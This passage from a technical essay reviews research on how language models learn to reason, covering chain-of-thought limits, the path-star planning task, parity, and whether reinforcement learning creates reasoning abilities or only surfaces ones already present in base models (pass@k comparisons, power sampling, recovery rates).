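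To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal describe parameters that make each new token record one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The model can look up these records when it produces later tokens. The construction needs an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, and slightly unusual versions of two other components. The limits on what transformers can do hold without those assumptions. These limits concern growing inputs, so a network with enough layers can still follow short lists of cup instructions without writing out intermediate steps.

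He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that a different kind of training couldn't get around the limits. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. A model whose chain of thought is replaced with filler can't exceed that ceiling, however it was trained. They tested this on a version of the cup puzzle with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that had learned to write out the intermediate arrangements solved every length tested, up to 128 instructions, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased those arrangements. Reinforcement learning didn't change this result.

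Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, so these models clearly relied heavily on it. Another model might need fewer written steps, since nobody knows how well a model could do on these problems without them.

These results support the need for serial steps and somewhere to store their outputs, which Byrnes's side of the argument already accepts. They don't support the claim that reasoning needs its own learning algorithm, because the limits apply no matter which algorithm set the parameters, so a second one couldn't remove them.

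They also don't show that training will find the right parameters. One example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues note in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) that a small, shallow transformer can represent the answer for strings of any length. But researchers believe that a network trained only on strings and their answers would need exponentially more examples as the strings get longer. Using almost all the bits doesn't help the network predict the answer, because one remaining bit can flip it. If the training examples also show the running result after each bit, the task becomes easy, because each step combines only two values.

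### Connecting things never seen together

Most text doesn't spell out every step, so it matters what a learner can get from fragments. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) argues that reasoning helps, even though it adds no new data, because experience is local. A web page about France may name its capital, and a page about Paris may describe the city's climate, but few pages say what the climate of France's capital is. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then combine two facts it has seen many times.

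Suppose A, B and C are events, and that A affects C only through B. A learner has often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. From its experience it knows that

P(B|A) = 0.9, P(C|B) = 0.8 and P(C|not B) = 0.1.

Now it observes A and has to estimate the chance of C. Going through B gives

P(C|A) = (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.73.

A learner that tries to answer directly has no data on A and C together, so it might fall back on the overall frequency of C. If A happens half the time and P(B|not A) = 0.1, then B also happens half the time, and the overall frequency of C is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45. Only the learner that goes through B gets the right answer, even though both have had the same experience.

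Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which training shows only neighbouring pairs. Their idealised learner minimises its prediction error plus a term that pulls every estimate towards treating all values as equally likely. For a pair it has never seen, only that pull affects the direct estimate, which is therefore uniform, or 0.5 for a yes-or-no variable. The estimates for neighbouring pairs are only partly distorted, so chaining them keeps some of the true relationship. The same reasoning applies if the learner's estimates are pulled towards overall frequencies instead. If each estimate in the example moved a tenth of the way towards the overall frequency, going through B would give about 0.68, which is still much closer to 0.73 than 0.45 is.

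The theorem describes the best solution to a training objective but doesn't establish whether a real network would reach it, so they also ran an experiment. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another through a random network of links. For each world they trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples. Each sample listed values, such as "X42=1", for only a neighbourhood of linked variables. In every world, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. They then tested how well the transformer could estimate one variable in such a pair from the other.

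The models did better when they generated other variables before the target than when they answered directly. They did about as well with variables they chose themselves as with the ideal ones, while irrelevant variables didn't help. The variables they chose covered every route of influence between the two variables about 70% of the time.

The benefit of intermediate steps largely vanished when each sample showed almost all the variables. When the samples grouped variables that had little to do with each other, the models learned few reliable relationships to chain together. With local data and intermediate steps, the models came very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all the variables, including the test pairs side by side, needed more than three times as much training to do as well when it answered directly.

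In these worlds, prediction alone taught both the steps and a usable way of choosing them, without any reward for correct answers. This counts against the claim that reasoning always needs a separate learner or a second training stage. However, the steps did not have to be chosen very carefully. The experimenters averaged over ten attempts, and with only one or two, the intermediate steps made the estimates worse than direct answers. Long detours through other variables did little harm, whereas a detour in a proof can fail to reach the conclusion. The experimenters also chose worlds with strong links, and they note that people often reason with abstract principles, which make it harder to choose a useful step.

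### A task that prediction fails to teach

The best-known result on the other side comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from one central point. The model sees a shuffled list of links, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Suppose the links are

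1→8, 3→9, 7→5, 9→4, 7→3, 5→1

and the model has to go from 7 to 8. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. The only real decision is whether to go to 5 or 3 first, and a person can settle it by working backwards from 8 to 1 to 5.

Transformers trained on 200,000 such graphs did no better than picking an arm at random. They got about 49% right with two arms, 19% with five and 8% to 10% with ten, even though the test graphs were of the same kind as the training graphs. GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, and Mamba, a network with a different design, also failed.

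Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way training presents the answer. In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token given all the correct earlier tokens. When it has to predict the 1 in 7, 5, 1, 8, the 5 is already in its input, so it only has to look up the link that starts with 5. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The shortcut works for every token except the first choice, which requires the model to trace the whole arm backwards internally. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens no longer provide a training signal for learning to do this.

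Learning the first choice alone is hard because the possibilities multiply with every step, as with the ten-step proof, and almost all the wrong ones score equally badly, even those that are partly right. This leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. GPT-2 Large, trained on the first choice alone, still did no better than chance.

Two changes support this explanation. When the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to centre, nearly all of them solved nearly every graph. When training hid the earlier answer tokens, which removed the shortcut, GPT-2 Large scored about 98% or more on four of six kinds of graph and zero on the other two. The smaller models mostly failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that their general argument isn't a formal proof and they don't know whether the failure affects ordinary text.

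In this task, the model must make its first choice without writing any reasoning beforehand. Writing the path backwards amounts to writing out the steps in the order in which the model can work them out. So the experiment shows a failure to learn silent planning, and the same training objective succeeds once the steps are written out. This fits the view that reasoning is a series of ordinary steps linked by a working memory. It also suggests that prediction might struggle with text that presents results in a different order from the one in which its author found them. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story whose opening depends on a twist that the writer planned in advance.

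Later work has narrowed the result. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found alternative settings in which teacher forcing works, and argued that part of the problem was how the task represents the graph. Frydenlund's 2025 follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made the task learnable on small graphs in several ways, including sometimes naming a point partway along the arm as the goal and mixing arms of different lengths. Both leave the shortcut available, but they add easier versions of the same problem, so the model can learn to trace one link, then two, then more. None of the methods scaled well to larger graphs, and Frydenlund leaves open why the original task is so hard. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that parity problems can be embedded in these graphs, which may help explain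 the difficulty.

Changing what the network predicts can also help it learn to plan. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a tree-shaped task without the shortcut. Ordinary next-token training begins to learn planning on this task, but training to predict several future tokens at once does better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and reports close to 100% accuracy on the star graphs. Both methods train the same parameters on new objectives, without adding a learning mechanism reserved for planning.

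Nagarajan co-wrote perhaps the most surprising reply, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). The model memorised the links of one huge star graph during training, instead of reading a fresh graph each time. Given the end of an arm, it then had to name the arm's first point without writing anything in between. It practised on three quarters of the arms and was tested on the rest, where it reached as much as 100% accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 points.

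The search argument implies that this should have been hopeless. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network had given points on the same arm similar internal representations, including points that never appeared together in training, so it could find the start of an arm by finding the nearest match. The similarity appeared even when the researchers trained the network only on individual links, with no path-finding, and they say they can't fully explain why.

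This complicates the A–B–C example. A network that has never seen A with C doesn't have to rely on the overall frequency of C, because memorising A–B and B–C may already have placed A near C. Prystawski and colleagues found that their models relied on overall frequencies most clearly when the training data grouped unrelated variables. When the data was properly local, the direct estimates differed substantially from those frequencies. The evidence for such silent reasoning is so far limited to artificial tasks and to facts the network has stored. A new problem given in the prompt still seems to need written steps.

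### Why reward can help after prediction

Tsilivis and colleagues offer a theory of what reinforcement learning adds after training on prediction. They assume that the training text already contains good but rare worked solutions to a problem. Their test case is the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples show the running result after every bit and then the final answer. The rest give only the answer.

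A model trained by prediction quickly learns the long form, which writes out the steps, but barely learns the short form. It therefore imitates the mixture of the two. A quarter of the time it writes out the steps and gets the answer right, and otherwise it guesses. If it samples its outputs at random, it is right 62.5% of the time. If it always picks the most probable next token, it is right only half the time, even after nearly 13 million training sequences.

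If 25 of 100 outputs for one string of bits are long, all 25 begin with the value of the first bit. The other 75 are short guesses, and about half of them, 37.5, begin with the same value. After that first token, 25 outputs continue and 37.5 stop, so stopping is more probable and the model doesn't write out its steps. Stopping and continuing are equally probable when a third of the examples are long. Tsilivis and colleagues derive this threshold for a simplified model, and their transformers switched at about the same point.

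Now add reward. In one simple method the model generates answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. All 25 long outputs survive, but only half of the 75 short ones do, so the long form rises from 25% of the data to 25/62.5, or 40%. That is above the threshold, and the model now works through every problem and gets it right. In general, if p is the share of long outputs before a round of this, the share afterwards is

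2p/(1 + p).

If the share of worked solutions starts at 1%, it passes a third after six rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for their simplified model, the whole procedure is efficient unless worked solutions are exponentially rare. Their transformers improved just as abruptly, going from guessing to 100% accuracy after a small number of extra sequences.

The second training stage in the method just described makes a large difference, but the learning algorithm hardly changes. The stage is still next-token prediction, with the model's own correct answers as the text. It teaches the model to compute parity step by step every time, which the model already knew how to do but didn't do reliably. Anything else that reliably made the model write out its steps would presumably work too. With only 11 or 12 bits, prediction alone eventually succeeded, so the advantage of the second stage is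 that it takes less training.

Less artificial data gave partly similar results. When transformers learned to multiply five-digit numbers from a mixture with few worked solutions, their accuracy stayed near zero until reinforcement learning raised it sharply. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in only a tenth of the examples, the models never learned the long form from prediction, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its performance to that of a model fine-tuned with worked solutions for every problem. The first model then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. They suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining, which their theory doesn't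 cover.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in one simple case, reward can teach a model intermediate steps without worked solutions to imitate. The model is given two separate chains of links and a starting point, and must find the end of the chain that contains that point. It may write intermediate points, but it earns a reward only if the final one is correct. It could succeed by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it happened to reach the end, but policy gradient leads a one-layer transformer to follow the links one by one. This method also works on longer chains than those used in training.

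The proof requires that enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, where a few steps suffice. Without them, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training. This is a precise form of the problem of the first success, and starting with short problems solves it. The one-layer network is far simpler than a real language model, though Ran-Milo and colleagues report consistent results from training larger pretrained models on mathematics.

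## Language models before and after reinforcement learning

In experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, reward led small transformers to rely on a method that was already in their training text, but rare. Large language models are trained on far more varied text, so it is harder to say what reinforcement learning does to them. It might create an ability to reason, or only bring out one that pretraining had already produced. Which of these is closer to the truth matters for whether reasoning needs its own learning process, because reinforcement learning after pretraining is the clearest candidate in today's AI systems for a separate outer loop, in the sense of a second training stage.

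The algorithm treats writing as a sequence of actions, much as Byrnes treats thinking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the state as the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action as the next token.

One widely used algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and compares them with one another. Each answer gets a score called its advantage,

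A = (r − m)/s

where r is the answer's reward, m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Then m is 0.125 and s is about 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. Training makes the tokens of the correct answer more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable.

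The problem of the first success arises here too. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the reward about that question.

### Prompting and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Before anyone trained large models this way, researchers found that a prompt alone could get them to reason step by step. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and large models wrote out steps for new problems and solved more of them correctly. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Neither method changes any parameters, so the ability must have come from earlier training.

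Prompting is one of several ways to get part of RL's gain without RL. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with RL on a model from Alibaba's open Qwen family. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 39.6% without examples in the prompt and 74.8% with them, while the RL-trained model solved 76.0% without examples. On the harder competition problems of MATH-500, the three figures were 36.0%, 45.2% and 61.4%. Examples in the prompt therefore gave nearly all of RL's gain on the school problems but only about a third of it on the competition problems.

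The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known case for RL in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company applied GRPO directly to a base model, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates good answers. It rewarded correct final answers and a required format, but not any particular way of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to recheck its work.

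That is a very large improvement, but single-attempt accuracy can't show which of the two explanations is right. If a model goes from solving a problem one time in twenty to solving it every time, its accuracy rises greatly even though it could already solve the problem before.

### Counting solutions over many attempts

Researchers try to separate the two by giving both models many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, the chance of at least one success is

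1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy. With a large k it counts roughly how many problems the model can solve at all.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt. After RL, the model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained model averages 40% and the base model 5%. With 14 attempts, they are about level, at 50% and 51%. With 100 attempts, the base model reaches 99% while the RL-trained model stays at 50%, so the two curves cross when scores are plotted against the number of attempts, k.

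### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions that other groups had trained by RL. They used six sets of mathematics problems. They also tested RL-trained models on programming and on mathematics with pictures, but in those tests the starting models had already had some training after pretraining.

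The RL-trained models were ahead with few attempts, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two RL-trained models known for high AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but lost the lead as the number of attempts grew.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it at intervals on competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

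| Steps of RL | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came early, while the losses grew later. But losses did not occur in every case. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on MATH500, all six left the model slightly better than the base model, even at 256 attempts.

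Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved. In a check of just two problems, the base model also assigned about as much probability to the RL-trained model's solutions as to those it was likely to generate itself. They concluded that RL had not taught the models fundamentally new reasoning.

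By contrast, a distilled model, which had learned to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, solved clearly more problems than its base model for every k. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared imitation and RL more closely by training the same Qwen model with each method on the same dataset. Imitation maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four.

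Distillation uses the same objective as pretraining. In these comparisons, training with that objective on better text extended the model's range more than RL did. RL still contributed, because DeepSeek had used it to train the teacher whose reasoning the distilled model copied.

### Longer training

One possible reply is that the researchers stopped training too early, as Mingjie Liu and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued in the 2025 ProRL paper. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, using several measures to keep its answers varied. They reported that long training extends what a model can solve, especially in areas where the base model is weak. They started with a distilled model, which had already picked up habits of reasoning from a stronger one.

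Four ProRL researchers later worked with Wu and colleagues to compare results question by question. The comparison covered about 3,400 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts on most questions. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics.

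The results differed a lot by task. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, a ProRL model solved 96% in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the ProRL model led at first, with 28% against 4%, but trailed with more attempts, with 30% against 40%. On a harder graph-colouring task and two other kinds of puzzle, it kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Those three tasks are probably the best evidence that long RL can add something, since a thousand or more extra attempts didn't close the gap.

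*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collects high-school competition problems that small open models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. It tests several trained models on the problems that their own starting models had failed. The two ProRL models solved 8% and 10%. Skywork-OR1, another RL-trained model, whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21%. Two distilled models solved 59% and 66%. The groups began from different models, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, and testing only on earlier failures can't show whether a model has lost the ability to solve other problems. But the results do suggest that RL sometimes enables a model to solve new problems and that imitating a good teacher enables it to solve more.

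Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, suggest why the gains are so hard to see. Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training. If its true chance of success is near one in eight, it is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. The practice still makes the model's answers less varied, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems. In their training run, passes 5 to 20 through the problems raised accuracy on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

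They then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO learns nothing from such problems because it subtracts the group's average reward. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so the model learned to avoid the mistakes it had made, which left more probability for other answers.

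The new successes could be due to luck. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. If its ability doesn't change and it succeeds once in 512 attempts, there is a 50% chance that the success falls in the second half. Chen and colleagues calculate that a problem needs at least five new successes before luck becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

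Cai and colleagues got larger gains by combining RL with a teacher's worked solutions. They looked for problems near or just beyond what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base level across five models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by half a point. The worked solutions supplied the first successes that RL can't produce by itself, so the gains didn't come from RL alone.

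### Twenty-nine repaired problems

Du and colleagues ran a more direct test. They had a small Qwen model that specialises in mathematics answer GSM8K problems before and after RL, always choosing its most probable next token, and found 29 that it got wrong before and right after. Then they had the base model try each of these problems 64 times, choosing its tokens with some randomness. It solved 23.5% of them in one attempt on average, 60% within four, 91% within sixteen and all 29 within 64. The model could therefore already find these solutions fairly often before RL.

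Much of the measured improvement in Du and colleagues' main model, another small Qwen, came from formatting answers correctly rather than from better reasoning. The reward required the final answer to appear inside a particular pair of tags or a box. During a short run of RL, the share of answers that were both correct and properly marked rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When they ignored the format, the share of correct answers rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the base model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the tags.

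The improvement seemed to level off because the training schedule had been shrinking each update. Du and colleagues restarted from that point with a constant step size and trained for 2,000 more steps. Accuracy with the format ignored reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model on the same test. The share of answers that were both correct and properly marked, which the reward tracks, rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. Longer training therefore improved the reasoning by about 11 points, much less than the 36-point gain in reward.

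The 29 problems are not enough to show what RL does in general. They come from a school-level test, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. These conditions are close to ideal for finding every solution in the base model. Chen et al. and Wu et al. used harder problems and found some that the base model never solved.

### What a rare success is worth

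With enough attempts, a model can also be right by accident. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a single correct answer in a thousand attempts is weak evidence of reasoning. Guessing probably helps base models more than RL-trained ones at large k, because RL tends to make a model's final answers less varied.

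Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. They took 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. They found the same for five out of six of the hardest AIME problems, with one unclear case left out. The curves also crossed for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the whole series of tests. So luck inflates some of the figures but doesn't explain the whole pattern.

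Contamination is harder to rule out. If a problem was in a model's pretraining data, the model might recall the answer once in a few hundred attempts, which would look like a hidden ability to reason. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out one large collection of problems because it was in the pretraining data of Qwen's mathematics models. Most of this research mainly studies Qwen models, so contamination could make base models in general look more capable than they are. Careless grading makes them look less capable. Some grading programs check only the first or the last boxed answer, and Chen and colleagues found that accepting any correct boxed answer raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

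Even with perfect grading, it isn't obvious that one success in a thousand attempts means a model can solve a problem. A language model assigns some probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, so some cut-off is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues therefore discuss only the problems a model solves within a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues reply that they used 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is well within practical limits. That's reasonable, but pass@k also relies on something outside the model to pick out the correct answer, and we would give little credit to a student who wrote a thousand proofs, one of them valid, and couldn't tell which it was.

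The cut-off matters more as solutions get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step of a proof right with probability 0.5, and RL raises this to 0.98. The base model completes a ten-step proof about once in a thousand attempts, and the RL-trained model completes it 82% of the time. By the pass@1024 measure, RL has mostly made an existing ability more frequent. For a forty-step proof, the base model succeeds about once in a trillion attempts and the RL-trained model 45% of the time, so the same improvement per step appears to have created a new ability.

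I think this is the main reason the two camps misunderstand each other. Making each step more reliable can let a model find whole solutions that the base model would never find in practice. The example assumes that the steps are independent and that the improvement carries over to longer problems, which researchers can test properly only with synthetic data, where they know what the model has seen.

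### Why some base models improve and others don't

If RL builds on abilities the base model already has, its results should depend heavily on that model. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave identical RL training to a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

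Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in what the models wrote:

- checking results
- giving up on an approach that isn't working and trying another, which they call backtracking
- setting intermediate goals
- working backwards from the target

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. Its scores rose sharply as checking and backtracking became more common. Llama hardly developed these behaviors during training.

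To find out whether the habits were the cause, they first trained Llama to imitate Countdown solutions that contained them, written by another language model. RL then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. RL worked equally well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the habits were present. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length alone didn't help. When the examples contained all four habits, RL strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

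Countdown examples might have taught Llama something specific to the game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore continued Llama's pretraining on general mathematical text from the web, selected and rewritten to emphasize the same habits. Llama again improved as much as Qwen during RL.

In this experiment, a model learned to check its work and backtrack by predicting text, and reward then determined which of these habits it kept. Both stages changed the same parameters by gradient descent. Checking and backtracking are forms of metacognition, which a hierarchical view of the mind might assign to a special supervisor. The experiment is good evidence that a system can learn at least some run-time control without a separate reasoning learner. However, it covered only one game and two small models, and the text they learned the habits from ultimately came from people or a stronger model.

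Two follow-ups suggest that the right habits matter in other settings too. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) reports that models that backtrack can discover new strategies under RL, while models that don't backtrack show limited or mixed gains. *How Much Backtracking is Enough* (2025) finds that simple preparation before RL helps on easier tasks but falls short on harder ones, which need examples with more deliberate backtracking.

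### Larger and closed models

To compare a model's performance over many attempts before and after RL, researchers need access to both versions, so they use open models, mostly small ones. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and the later pass@k studies used models with 14 billion or fewer. Chen and colleagues worked at 7 billion parameters and leave open whether their findings hold for larger models.

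Outsiders can't run such a comparison on a system whose base version is private. Even with an open model, it can be hard to tell where a gain came from. Pan and colleagues point out that the effect of the reward is mixed up with the effects of the RL algorithm, the training data and the way the model samples its answers. If a company also keeps those details private, nobody outside it can say how much of a model's ability came from pretraining and how much from the second stage.

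## Recovering the gains of reinforcement learning from the base model

Giving a base model hundreds of attempts shows whether it can ever reach a correct solution, but something else still has to pick that solution out. Researchers have therefore also tried to improve the base model's single attempts. They give it a little help while it writes, without changing its parameters, and measure how much of the RL-trained model's advantage this reproduces. If a little help is enough to reproduce that advantage, the base model probably had most of the parts of reasoning already. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) concludes that the reasoning abilities credited to RL are largely latent in the base model.

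The usual measure is the recovery rate:

recovery = (score with help − base score) / (RL-trained score − base score)

If the base model solves 10% of the problems and the RL-trained model solves 20%, then a method that brings the base model to 15% recovers half of the gain. How to interpret a high recovery rate depends on what information the method uses. The cleanest test uses only the base model's own probabilities, because they contain nothing learned through RL. A method that copies some of the RL-trained model's choices may be copying what RL added.

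### Sharpening the base model's own probabilities

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, took nothing from an RL-trained model. Their method, power sampling, raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

where the sum runs over all possible answers x′. They mostly used α = 4, which makes an answer that was twice as probable as another 16 times as probable. This is called sharpening.

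Low-temperature sampling, an older kind of sharpening that takes less compute, applies the power to each next token separately. It and power sampling can favour different beginnings, as in this example modelled on one by Karan and Du. Suppose a solution can start with beginning A, which leads to one complete answer with an overall probability of 0.4, or beginning B, which leads to three answers with an overall probability of 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling chooses B 60% of the time. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it chooses B about 84% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by three times 0.2⁴, so it chooses A about 84% of the time. It favours a beginning that leads to one answer the model gives a fairly high probability over a beginning that leads to several less probable ones.

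Adding up the probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it, then keeps the old or new version using a rule that favours the more probable one. It does this ten times before moving on to the next block. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling and never checks whether an answer is correct.

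On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialises in mathematics from 49.6% to 74.8%. The same model scored 78.5% after GRPO, so power sampling recovered 87% of the gain. However, low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, recovering two thirds of the gain. On a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the GRPO model scored 53.7%, but the GRPO training had covered only mathematics.

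It isn't clear that the power distribution itself helps. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing methods don't come close to sampling from it with realistic amounts of computation. They tend to keep the candidates to which the base model assigns the highest probability. A simpler procedure that does this directly, keeping and copying the four most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, solved 70.0% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for one of the elaborate samplers. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same model to match the power distribution closely, its answers became uselessly short, since a text with fewer tokens tends to have a higher probability. Whether the gains come from the power distribution or from keeping probable candidates matters little for the question of what RL adds,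 because in both cases the base model's own probabilities were enough to find better answers.

Training can also build the sharpening into the model. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains one copy of a model on answers weighted by a frozen copy's probabilities. It reports gains of up to 23 points on MATH500 over the model before this training, sampled at the same temperature. This is a second training stage, but its signal comes from probabilities the model already assigned, not from checking the answers.

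### A retest on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of help on one model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained an RL version with GRPO, without first having it imitate worked solutions, and removed from the training data any problems that duplicated those in the 2022 or 2023 AIME.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%, so power sampling recovered only 18% of RL's gain. Two other pairs of models gave 19% and 27%. Karan and Du's figure of 87% is higher partly because the baselines differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model at a fairly low temperature, so their baseline included some sharpening. Karan and Du's figure falls to 61% when measured from their low-temperature score. The rest of the difference may come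 from the models or from the RL training, which differed between the two studies.

On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling didn't consistently recover any of this gain. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling both solved 10.0%. On the 30 from 2025, power sampling solved 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but always taking the most probable token solved 13.3%.

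Sharpening can help only where the model's more probable answers tend to be correct. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a problem a probability of 0.75 and the correct answer 0.25. With α = 4, the correct answer's probability falls to about 1%. A base model that gets nine out of ten AIME attempts wrong may often be in that position. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns of a similar problem with sampling many answers and looking for agreement, because the answers can agree and still be wrong. Long solutions caused another problem in the AIME test. With power sampling, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

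On problems the base model already solves most of the time, its probabilities contain a good part of what RL brings out. They seem to contain much less on harder problems, at least in a form this method can use.

### One borrowed word

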